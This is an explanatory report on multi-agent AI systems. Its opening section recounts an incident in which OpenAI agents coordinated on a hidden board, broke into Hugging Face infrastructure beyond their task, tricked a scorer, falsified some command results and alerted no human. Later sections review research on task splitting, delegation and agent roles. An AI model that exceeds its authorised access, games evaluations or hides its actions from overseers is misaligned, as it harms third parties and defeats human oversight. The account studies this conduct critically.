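Only a quarter mentioned an assignment, and only a fifth mentioned helping. Most wanted something they thought would be useful to both themselves and the others. The sacrifices are also less selfless than they first appear, because many of the volunteers believed they had already failed. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But this can't explain everything, because some agents left information for the board that could only arrive after they had stopped running.

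Agents often recognised that the intrusion was outside their task. One continued anyway, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the intrusion, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. A few agents refused. No agent alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered doing so.

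The coordinator played a minor part in the intrusion. New coordinators emerged and assigned agents to "lanes". The eleven most important coordinators had all stopped running by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. A large share of the other agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down, so the fall in activity is weak evidence that the group depended on its leaders.

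### Why they organised

OpenAI attributes the unauthorised communication to training. It trains its models to start subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. In rare cases, agents that lacked this tool during training improvised their own channel, and training then reinforced the habit. The internal research model behind about 95% of the July agents had been trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. Part of its training took place while an earlier improvised board existed.

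Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds that OpenAI believes training agents as subagents played an important role in making them defer to other agents. Anderson is a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems. Some of the July behaviour fits this explanation. One agent stopped because it judged its next step to be unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline. Another agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner but dropped the idea as soon as a peer vetoed it. But agents also ignored holds and haggled over commitments, so they did not always defer. Testing the explanation would require running the same experiment with a model that had no subagent training, and nobody has published such a comparison.

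The agents' readiness to look for peers and write to them probably came from training, even if OpenAI never intended it. The way they organised themselves is a better candidate for emergent behaviour. No prompt named a coordinator, recruiters or mailboxes, and the agents' messages show them working out these arrangements over several days. Still, "owner", "veto" and "mailbox" are ordinary words from human workplaces and will have appeared many times in the models' training data.

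Anderson also questions how much the board changed its members. Agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so they may have joined readily because the group gave them an excuse for what they were already doing. This would also help explain why no agent reported the others. The numbers partly support Anderson, since only about 1,200 of tens of thousands of agents took part and nearly all the tasks they discussed were unsolved.

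But an agent inclined to cheat on a test may not be willing to break into another company, and agents cited their peers when they did so. In the board's early hours, most messages came from agents working together on valid solutions, which broke the rule on isolation but was not an attempt to fool the scorer. By 10 July, most messages were about tricking it. New agents joining may account for some of this shift, so it doesn't prove that the board made any agent more willing to cheat. Proving that would require comparing similar agents, only some of which see the board, as in experiments on copied misconduct. Whatever the result, a prior inclination to cheat could explain which agents joined, but not how they came to have recruiters and vetoes.

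### How far to trust the account

Wijk and colleagues had six days on site. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier boards, the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI's response. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes criticism of both the time limit and the scope. Within that scope, the records were nearly complete by the end. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and could identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages.

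Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The researchers themselves took PHASEONE for a phase of some project on their first two visits, and learned only on the third that it was an agent's name. The basic story of the handover is fairly secure, because the researchers could trace messages to particular agents. Figures such as the coordinator's 10% are rough,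 and that one combines two ways of deciding what counts as an assignment.

OpenAI redacted some details and let the researchers quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning verbatim, so they paraphrased the rest. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any omission important to their conclusions. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their own commands. The cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

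The most serious gap is that nobody has rerun the incident. OpenAI restricted access to the main model afterwards, and the researchers could not query it, so there is no run with the board switched off and no baseline of an agent working alone. The test also ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's system prompt and harness could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. We therefore can't infer from the July incident how often agents in ordinary use would do this. The evaluation measured break-ins, not whether such agents would still organise.

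### The group on the wiki

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues reported another group in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026). They found about 18,000 posts on public websites, most of them on a German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The posters identified themselves as OpenAI agents. They were working on timed series of questions that required looking things up online, and they used the wiki to ask for answers and pool results.

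The agents first managed to write to the wiki on 24 May, when they posted lists of useful links. Activity jumped on 16 June, as they began to address each other directly, and stopped almost completely after 22 June. Von Arx and colleagues believe these agents were a different group from the one that entered Hugging Face. The researchers could read only the agents' posts, not their reasoning, so they know less about why these agents cooperated than Wijk and colleagues do about the July group.

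A second group of agents makes it less likely that the July organisation was a one-off that required a hacking test with impossible tasks. It is weaker evidence about AI agents in general, because both groups seem to have come from the same company in the same few months and may well have learned to organise through similar training.

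## Deciding whether to divide a task among several agents

The July agents formed a group after they got stuck on their own. A designer usually has to choose between one agent and several before the work starts. Four questions help, and it is best to take them in this order because the answer to the first can settle the matter:

1. Does the task have parts that don't wait on one another? If every step needs the result of the step before, use one agent.
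2. How well does one agent already do? Run it on a sample of tasks. If it succeeds on about half of them or more, extra agents often make things worse.
3. How many tools does the work need? When agents share a budget, each has less of it for handling the tools.
4. What does coordination cost? Messages and handovers use tokens that a single agent could spend on the task.

Most of the evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who measured all four. The evidence is fairly good for the first two questions and weak for the third.

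### The experiment

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, both as single agents and in groups with independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid topologies. One model was unavailable for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Each group had three working agents, plus an orchestrator if the topology required one. All configurations used the same task prompts and tools. The researchers also matched budgets at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, so a single agent could use as many tokens as a whole group.

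| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tools | One agent's success rate | Best group, relative to one agent | Worst group, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 5 | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 3 | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office jobs such as email and calendars | 16 | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
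| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 2 | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 7 | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 4 | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The changes are relative. In finance, centralized groups raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, and in Minecraft, independent groups lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0%. On average across all benchmarks and topologies, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents.

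### Parts that wait on one another

Kim and colleagues use the example of crafting a wall from diorite, a kind of stone, to show what went wrong in Minecraft. A single agent needs three steps. It looks up the recipe (six blocks in a two-by-three pattern), moves the blocks onto the crafting grid, and crafts the wall.

A centralized group assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item. But looking up the recipe takes no time, and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything necessary. It could not start early, because it had to know the pattern before placing the blocks. The group did no more useful work than the lone agent and used part of its budget on messages.

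In finance, the parts of the task were independent. When assessing a merger, a single agent searched the news, then the company's official filings, then other sources one at a time, and its coverage was limited. In a centralized group, one agent researched news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effect on operations, without having to wait for each other. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

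The equal budget makes sequential work especially hard for a group. If a chain of steps takes nearly the whole budget, three agents with a third of it each may all run out partway. The 70% loss therefore comes partly from splitting the budget, and a team that gave every agent a full budget might lose less. The two benchmarks also differ in more than structure, since a single agent already succeeded on 57% of the Minecraft tasks but only 35% of the financial ones.

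### How well one agent already does

Kim and colleagues found that additional agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This figure comes from an equation that they fitted to all 260 configurations. To find the threshold, they used two of its terms:

$$0.040\,N - 0.236\,P N$$

$N$ is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, and $P$ is the single agent's success rate, both measured in standard deviations from their average. Based on these two terms alone, adding agents raises the predicted score when $0.040 - 0.236P$ is positive, which means when $P$ is below $0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$. This threshold is slightly above the average success rate, and Kim and colleagues convert it to a success rate of about 45%.

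The crossing point is less certain than this suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and varying that number alone within the interval could move the crossing point anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to nearly 0.7 above it. The data also cover only six benchmarks, and runs on the same benchmark tend to resemble each other. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the second term was no longer significant (p = 0.105).

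They still call the ceiling their most robust finding because the term for the single agent's success rate by itself stayed significant (p = 0.004). But that term is positive, which means only that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for groups. A term that combines the single agent's success rate with error amplification also stayed significant (p = 0.030) and gives the ceiling some indirect support.

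The two software benchmarks test the 45% rule more directly. The rule correctly predicted whether groups would help in 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark. But each configuration was run on only 20 tasks, so one task changes the score by five percentage points, and the confidence intervals typically extend about 20 points either way. Below the threshold, the rule is easy to satisfy because the best of four groups only has to solve one more task than the lone agent. In three of the Terminal-Bench cases, the best group solved exactly one more. The results above the threshold are more convincing because even the best of four groups almost never beat one agent.

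In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. The threshold does not hold on Workbench, where decentralized groups did better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

Whether a given job is worth dividing also changes as models improve. On the bug-fixing benchmark, the small GPT-5 nano solved 5% of tasks alone and 35% in a centralized group. Gemini 3 Flash solved 80% alone, and none of its groups did better. A group that helped last year's model may waste money with this year's, so it makes sense to repeat the solo run after each upgrade.

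### Tools and the cost of coordination

Kim and colleagues argue that groups do worse when a job needs many tools, because each agent's small share of the budget leaves it too little to work out which tool to use and how. Their equation contains a term for this effect, but it too lost significance once they allowed for the small number of benchmarks (p = 0.205). The individual results don't show a clear pattern either. Decentralized groups gained on Workbench, which has 16 tools, while centralized groups lost 19% on Terminal-Bench, which has two. The paper also gives conflicting scores for hybrid groups on Workbench, 21% in one place and about 62% in another. A long list of tools is a reason to test a group carefully rather than rule it out.

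Coordination has a clearer cost. The next table counts *turns*, each of which is one round of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | Average turns per task | Overhead | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

Kim and colleagues describe overhead as the number of messages between agents, but their percentages match the extra turns taken compared with a single agent. For example, independent agents have an overhead of 58% although they never message each other. If every arrangement used 4,800 tokens, a single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and a hybrid group had about 110, which is very little for reading a message, thinking about it and acting.

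The paper is inconsistent about whether single agents and groups had equal budgets. Single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralized groups, although both succeeded about equally often, which implies that the groups used about three times as many tokens. The stated step limits also differ. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three subagents taking three steps in each of five rounds could take 45. Perhaps the researchers matched the tokens for reasoning but not those for messages. If the groups did use more tokens, their gains in finance required more computation than the paper implies, and a small budget is a weaker explanation for their losses in Minecraft.

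The number of turns also grows faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues extrapolate to about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, and conclude that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves too little for each one. In their own runs with larger groups, however, groups built on Gemini 2.0 Flash improved up to seven agents, though with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro the benefits faded at a smaller group size.

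### Whether the equation can choose for you

The full equation explains about 37% of the variation in success rates in configurations it was not fitted to ($R^2 = 0.373$), but it identifies the best arrangement in 87% of such cases, compared with 20% for random guessing. Identifying the best arrangement only requires getting the order right, not the scores. The test cases also came from the same six benchmarks as the rest of the data, so the equation had been fitted to results from groups doing the same kind of work. A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36% of the variation, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little.

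The equation did worse with newer models. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on web research, and for all three it predicted that a hybrid group would do best. The hybrids succeeded on 39% to 44% of tasks, while the best groups, either centralized or decentralized, reached 48% to 50%. The single agent's success rate was a better guide to how much a group would help. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 45% of tasks alone, and the best group gave a relative gain of only 6.7%, whereas the two Gemini models succeeded on about 35% alone and had relative gains of about 40%.

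These models all date from 2025, and the budgets were tiny by late-2026 standards. The advice to look for separable parts and to measure one agent first will probably remain valid longer than the 45% figure.

### Why one ideal agent would always be enough

In principle, a single decision maker never needs a group. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, proved a theorem to this effect. Let $E$ be everything that enters the system from outside, such as the request, web pages and the output of tools. Let $Y$ be the correct answer and $A$ the group's final action, with a loss $\ell(A, Y)$ that is larger the worse the action turns out. Someone who sees all of $E$ and uses it perfectly can get the expected loss down to

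$$V(E) = \inf_{\delta} \mathbb{E}[\ell(\delta(E), Y)]$$

where $\delta$ ranges over every possible rule for turning information into a decision. The theorem states that for any network of agents that pass messages forward without loops,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(A, Y)] \ge V(E)$$

This follows because the agents' messages depend only on $E$ and chance. A single decision maker with all of $E$ could therefore imitate the entire network, including its random choices, and take the same action. The best rule for that decision maker must do at least as well as this imitation.

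Handovers can only lose information. If the last agent receives a message $M$ instead of the evidence $E$, and the loss is logarithmic (a standard penalty for assigning a low probability to the truth), its expected loss rises by exactly $I(Y; E \mid M)$, the information about the answer $Y$ in $E$ but missing from $M$. Suppose a web page would make the bus report's orchestrator 90% sure that electric buses can climb the town's hills, and without it the odds are even. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits with the page and 1 bit without it, so if a subagent leaves the page out of its summary, the orchestrator's expected loss rises by 0.53 bits.

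Ao and colleagues also tested relays on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4.1 mini alone answered 90.7% correctly. A relay of three agents got 43.5%, and one of five agents got 22.5%, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy was 75.2% when three agents passed on a probability for each option. The plain relays lost so much accuracy that their results are better evidence of the harm done by poor messages than of the effects of delegation in general.

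In an Anthropic experiment with 2026 models, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts known to all four agents pointed to the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among individual agents. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. This agrees with the theorem, but the facts were few enough to fit easily into one agent's history.

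### Limited attention and new evidence

The theorem compares a group with an ideal reader, whose decisions never get worse with more information, but extra information can distract a real model. When Ao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini access to Wikipedia, its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 87.2%. Models also often get less accurate as their history grows, even when it still fits in the context window.

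*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models the trade-off between giving a task to one agent and splitting it among several. Each step a single agent takes adds to its history and makes mistakes more likely, an effect the paper calls the "attention tax". A chain of fresh agents keeps each history short, but the summaries passed between agents can lose information, which the paper calls the "handoff tax". In this model, splitting the task is better when the attention tax it avoids is larger than the handoff tax.

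Their running example is an agent that checks a ledger with one transaction per step. If a step fails with probability $\varepsilon$, its cost is $g = -\log(1 - \varepsilon)$, and these costs add up over the whole job. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a handover summary takes 300. For a history of $c$ tokens, the example sets

$$g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005\,c$$

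and each handover costs another 0.02. These figures are illustrative. Working them through for fresh agents that do five transactions each gives the chance of completing the entire ledger without a mistake:

| Transactions | One agent | A chain of agents, five transactions each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

The choice of design hardly matters with ten transactions, but with a hundred a single agent will almost certainly fail. If mistakes did not become more likely as the history grew, a single agent would always do better, consistent with the theorem.

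Anchan and Sen then measured both taxes on a real ledger task, without using results from complete chains. They predicted that chains of five-step agents would overtake a single agent at 10 transactions. Chains outperformed the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the predictions. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from one model and one task, and nobody tested fewer than 20 transactions, where the predicted crossover lies.

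A single agent can also avoid some of the problems of a long context by summarising its own history and continuing from the summary. This loses some information, as a handoff between agents does, but it doesn't need an orchestrator. For a long sequential job, it is a sensible alternative to try before building a group of agents.

The other way a real group can outperform a single agent is by gathering new evidence. The theorem assumes that the single decision maker receives everything the group receives, but in practice three subagents may read 120 web pages in the time one agent reads 40. Checks also help when they bring in new information. Ao and colleagues show that rereading a draft cannot improve the best achievable decision, while running a test or consulting an outside source can. In a later revision of their paper, they tested this on eight scheduling problems. A planner got five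 right, as did a reviewer that had only the planner's reports, but a reviewer that could open the original records got all eight right.

### A good split and a bad one

In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared six frameworks that automatically design groups of agents with a simpler method, which asks one model the same question five times and takes the majority answer. On science questions, web research and bug fixing, the simpler method generally did at least as well, often for less than a tenth of the cost. Groups helped noticeably only on very hard mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the generated "specialists" did much the same work, so using a group was effectively the same as asking one question several times, but at a higher cost.

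The benchmarks might have been unsuitable for groups, so Jwalapuram and colleagues made one whose problems divide naturally into parts. Each of its 588 problems contains a month of share prices and a list of investors' trades, and asks which investor reached a profit target first or last. An agent can work on one investor without knowing about the others. The automatic groups still did worse than generating five answers and taking a vote.

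With GPT-5, an expert-designed group of agents raised the score from 57.0 to 96.5, according to Anchan and Sen. One agent turned the question into a structured form. Ordinary code then ran the work for each investor in parallel, using one agent to find the prices and another to do the calculations, and compared the results. The design didn't help with GPT-4o, whose reasoning was too weak for the individual parts. Some of the gain may come from having code handle the coordination and final comparison, which is also possible with a single agent.

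### The search for software flaws

In its search for security flaws, published in August 2026, Anthropic also compared two ways of using many agents. The 45 agents with a shared forum chose where to look, while independent agents each searched a part of the code that the researchers had assigned. Both groups used the model Claude Mythos Preview.

| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
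| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |

The coordinating agents found more than twelve times as many flaws as the independent agents, using about four times as many tokens. But roughly half of those flaws were outside the core code, and the independent agents had instructions to stay inside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged that both groups used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from the freedom to search where flaws were easy to find, which agents could have without a forum.

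Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the larger group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible has reason to use both methods. Measuring how much the coordination contributed would require running the same 45 agents with the same freedom and number of tokens, but without the forum.

The job also suited a group unusually well, because an agent that overlooks a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. Programming together is harder. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, older models left much of their code unmerged.

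## Giving agents roles and handing over subtasks

To hand over a subtask, an orchestrator splits the task, writes a brief, chooses a recipient, grants it tools and authority, sets a stopping rule, and checks and merges the result. Designers often make some of these choices in advance by giving agents fixed roles, such as planner or reviewer. In the most careful experiment on such roles, they affected how often the group discovered that its first answer was wrong, but did not improve that first answer.

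### From splitting the task to merging the results

A good split leaves little information to pass between the parts. A split can also leave gaps. If the bus report's orchestrator gives "costs" to one subagent and "other towns' experience" to another, neither will check whether the depot's power supply can charge twenty buses overnight, because that question belongs to neither part. An orchestrator can also create too many parts or too few. Early versions of Anthropic's research system started 50 subagents for simple queries, according to the company's account, as quoted by Willison. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that at Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, the instruction to "generate many tasks" tended to produce only a few, and that asking for 20 to 100 tasks worked better.

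Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* suggests using a separate subagent when a subtask generates more than 1,000 tokens and the main task needs few of them. For example, one agent can read a customer's entire order history and pass on only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. The main agent never sees the rest, so someone has to know in advance what to extract.

The brief must contain everything the subagent needs, because it usually can't see the original request. The rules for orchestrators in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, require every subagent's prompt to be self-contained. Anthropic recommends including an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries, and lecture slides from UT Austin add a budget. A poor brief for the costs subagent would be:

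> Find out what electric buses cost.

A sound one might read:

> Estimate what it costs to own and run 20 electric city buses for 12 years, so that a town council can compare them with new diesel buses. The town's roads are steep. Include purchase, chargers, electricity, maintenance and battery replacement, plus any other large cost you find. Another agent is covering other towns' experience, so leave that out. Use public sources only and do not log in to anything. Return a table with each figure, its year and its source, and list below it whatever you could not find or found contradictory. Stop when two independent sources support each figure, or after 40 pages. If the task requires something this brief forbids, stop and report that.

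The sound brief rules out school buses and makes the chargers harder to forget. It also mentions the hills, which the council left out of its request, so the orchestrator can only include them if it asks the council. Listing costs is risky because Lin found that models concentrate on the listed items and neglect others, so the brief also includes a request for other large costs. Lin also found that prohibitions work better than reminders. For example, "no partial implementations" was more effective than telling agents to remember to finish.

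The next choice is which agent gets the brief. *AOrchestra* (2026), a system whose orchestrator creates subagents as it needs them, defines each one by its instruction, context, tools and model. To set the context, the orchestrator can start a fresh agent or return to one that has already worked on the problem. The *MS-Eval* rules favour returning to an agent that already has relevant context, which saves explaining everything again, but the agent may carry over its earlier mistakes. For reviews, the UT Austin slides recommend a fresh agent because it did not choose the solution and can criticise it without contradicting itself.

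Under the *MS-Eval* rules, subagents inherit the orchestrator's tools and permissions unless a configuration file overrides them. This is convenient, but it means that an agent that only has to look up prices can send email if the orchestrator can. Too little access is also a problem, since a read-only agent can't do a job that involves changing a file. An instruction such as "do not log in" works only if the agent obeys it, so withholding the password as well is safer.

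Without a stopping rule, an agent may keep working long after there is nothing left to find. Some of Anthropic's early agents searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist. Agents also stop too soon. One of Cursor's lead agents sometimes declared a project finished when it wasn't. A budget alone is not enough, because OpenAI's July agents kept working on impossible tasks until their budgets ran out. The rule should also define what counts as finished and what to do if the task turns out to be impossible.

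Combining the results of subtasks seems to be the hardest step. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, had ten models orchestrate groups on 400 problems, and used a language model to score how well each one split the task, delegated the parts and combined the results. Combining scored lowest overall and was a particular problem in long survey articles and tables of web research. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, summarises a similar result from another benchmark, Silo-Bench. In 1,620 experiments, agents exchanged the right information but often failed to work out the correct answer from it. An orchestrator may also fail to use a result it asked for, which *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists as "delegation without integration".

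Merging is easier if subagents return more than a result. At Cursor, workers also hand over their concerns, their findings and any deviations from the plan. A costs subagent that does this can warn the orchestrator that a price excludes the charger.

### Fourteen ways to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures found in records of runs from seven frameworks into 14 modes, called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Many of these modes correspond to a step in handing over a subtask.

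| Group | Failure modes and their share of all failures |
|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
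| Checking the result | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of the failures found and not of the runs.

In an example from the first group, Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company, for a version of the word game Wordle with a new word every day. The agents wrote a program with a short fixed list of words. In an example from the second group, a supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read in the documentation that the username was a phone number, but it used the email address without mentioning this. The third group includes a chess program that the agents approved because it compiled, although nobody had tested whether it followed the rules of chess.

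These shares, and the overall failure rates of 41% to 87% across the frameworks, come from older models such as GPT-4o and are not a forecast for groups of late-2026 models. The list of failures also depends on how the system works. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, repeating steps, losing the history and restarting the conversation do not occur as failures between agents that each keep their own context.

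Cemri and colleagues also tried two fixes on ChatDev without changing the model. Clearer role descriptions improved its success rate by 9.4%, and an added check against the overall goal improved it by 15.6%. Many failures remained after these fixes.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, wrong checks occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones; with Kimi K2, the figures were 83% and 43%. The comparison is partly circular, because if an agent approves a wrong final answer, its check was wrong almost by definition. The gap therefore doesn't show how many of the failed runs better checking would have saved.

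### What happened when researchers deleted the roles

Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, tested the effect of roles by removing them. Their groups had a Planner to break down a problem, an Executor to solve it and a Reviewer to criticise the answer, with the same model playing all three. In the role-free condition, all three agents got the same short prompt to continue the work and state their current best answer. The number of agents, the order of turns and the budget stayed the same. They tested three models on competition mathematics and two of those models on college science problems.

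In each cycle, every agent takes one turn. If the third agent approves the answer, it goes to an evaluator that has the correct solution. The evaluator either passes the answer or fails it and sends back a hint. If the third agent doesn't approve the answer, the group starts another cycle with no outside feedback. A run lasts at most six cycles.

In the mathematics runs, all three agents gave their own final answers in at least 84.6% of first cycles without roles and at most 12% with roles. Roles therefore created specialisation, mostly by keeping the Planner from answering. The size of the effect depends partly on the prompts' wording, since the role-free prompt asks every agent for an answer and the Planner's prompt forbids one.

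This specialisation did not lead to a better first answer. First answers were about equally accurate with and without roles for two of the models, and for the third, gpt-oss-120b, they were about five percentage points more accurate without roles. The groups differed more after a wrong answer, as the mathematics results for the model gemma-4 show:

| | With roles | Without roles |
|---|---|---|
| Answers submitted per run with a wrong first answer | 1.27 | 3.20 |
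| Share of those runs that ended with a correct answer | 22.2% | 60.9% |
| Final accuracy on all problems | 84.6% | 92.1% |

The role-free group recovered more often in all five combinations of model and subject, mainly, it seems, because the Reviewer, whose job was to criticise, often withheld approval. In 84 of gemma-4's 316 runs with a wrong first answer, the group with roles never submitted anything during its six cycles, so it received no feedback.

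Yang and colleagues then kept the role prompts but submitted the answer in every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. On 400 problems, gemma-4's recovery rate rose from 19.8% to 61.3%, close to the role-free group's 54.9%. This is much stronger evidence than the counts of submissions because only the submission rule changed, although it comes from one run with one model. The two kinds of group also recovered at almost the same rate when compared after equal numbers of verdicts. That comparison is rough because a group that received only one verdict had no chance to use it.

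Agents also need to see feedback on their answers. Role-free gemma-4 groups that submitted answers but did not see the verdicts recovered in only 5.1% of cases, and mostly repeated the same answer. When researchers test a role prompt by deleting it, they may also delete the place where feedback appears. The group will then do worse without the feedback, which can be mistaken for evidence that the roles helped.

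A further condition made roles stricter by requiring the Planner to fill in a form with no field for a final answer. Final accuracy did not improve, and between 8% and 17% of these runs never finished because agents kept producing messages in the wrong format.

The experiment favours groups that submit often, because the evaluator knows the right answer and asking it takes no more than another cycle. Similarly, it makes sense for a programming group with good automated tests to run them without waiting for a reviewer's approval. For the bus report, the evaluator's place is taken by a town council that may act on a wrong figure, so a reviewer who is reluctant to approve is more useful.

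### Roles that agents choose for themselves

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) let agents choose their own roles, which Yang's role-free agents weren't asked to do. The experiment covered eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. In the best-performing arrangement, agents took turns in a fixed order. Each one read everything the others had finished, then picked a role for itself or sat out.

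Groups of eight agents came up with 5,006 different role names. In one experiment, 38 agents chose to sit out, and in groups of 256, about 45% were idle. Groups of up to 64 agents had hierarchies at most two layers deep. Dochkina concludes that designers should give capable agents a mission and a protocol instead of roles.

The role names are weak evidence of specialisation. Groups of 64 agents produced 5,010 names, only four more than groups of eight, so the number of names seems to depend on the tasks and hardly at all on group size. A new name also doesn't show that an agent did anything new. The prompts may explain why Dochkina's agents specialised and Yang's did not, since Dochkina's had to choose a role and Yang's had to give an answer. The "layers" count how many agents in a row depended on one another's work, which doesn't necessarily mean that any agent managed another.

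To measure quality, Dochkina had another language model rate each result from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use:

$$Q = \frac{s_{\text{acc}} + s_{\text{comp}} + s_{\text{coh}} + s_{\text{act}}}{16}$$

Groups of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that chose their own roles scored 0.875, while groups with a coordinator that assigned roles scored 0.767. Dochkina reports this as a 14% gain, which amounts to 1.7 points out of 16. The tasks were synthetic, and no person rated the results. Dochkina acknowledges that model judges may score longer answers higher. On the same measure in another part of the study, the small GPT-4.1 mini surprisingly scored 0.971 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.689. Dochkina attributes this to rigid structures holding strong models back, but a problem with the runs or the judge is at least as plausible.

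Even if the scores are right, they don't show that choosing roles caused the gain. The agents that chose their roles also saw each other's finished work, while those under a coordinator worked in parallel and didn't. A separate test with groups of eight compared free and fixed roles more directly. Free choice raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594, about a third of a point out of 16, and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. Seeing finished work may well matter more than choosing roles.

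### Swarms that built a game

Anthropic tested roles on a larger job, giving swarms of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. One version of the prompt only told the agents to form teams and work together. Another specified which teams to form, such as core programming and play testing. A third made one agent the CEO and required the others to take assignments from it.

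The prompts made little difference. All three led to bad games, with baffling interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players. But because all the games were bad, we can't learn much from their quality about which organisation is better. Anthropic also averaged its published coordination measures over the three prompts, so readers can't use them to compare the prompts.

Coordination varied clearly with the choice of model. Agents proposed changes to the game through *pull requests*, which take effect only once merged into the main version. In swarms of 80, agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files.

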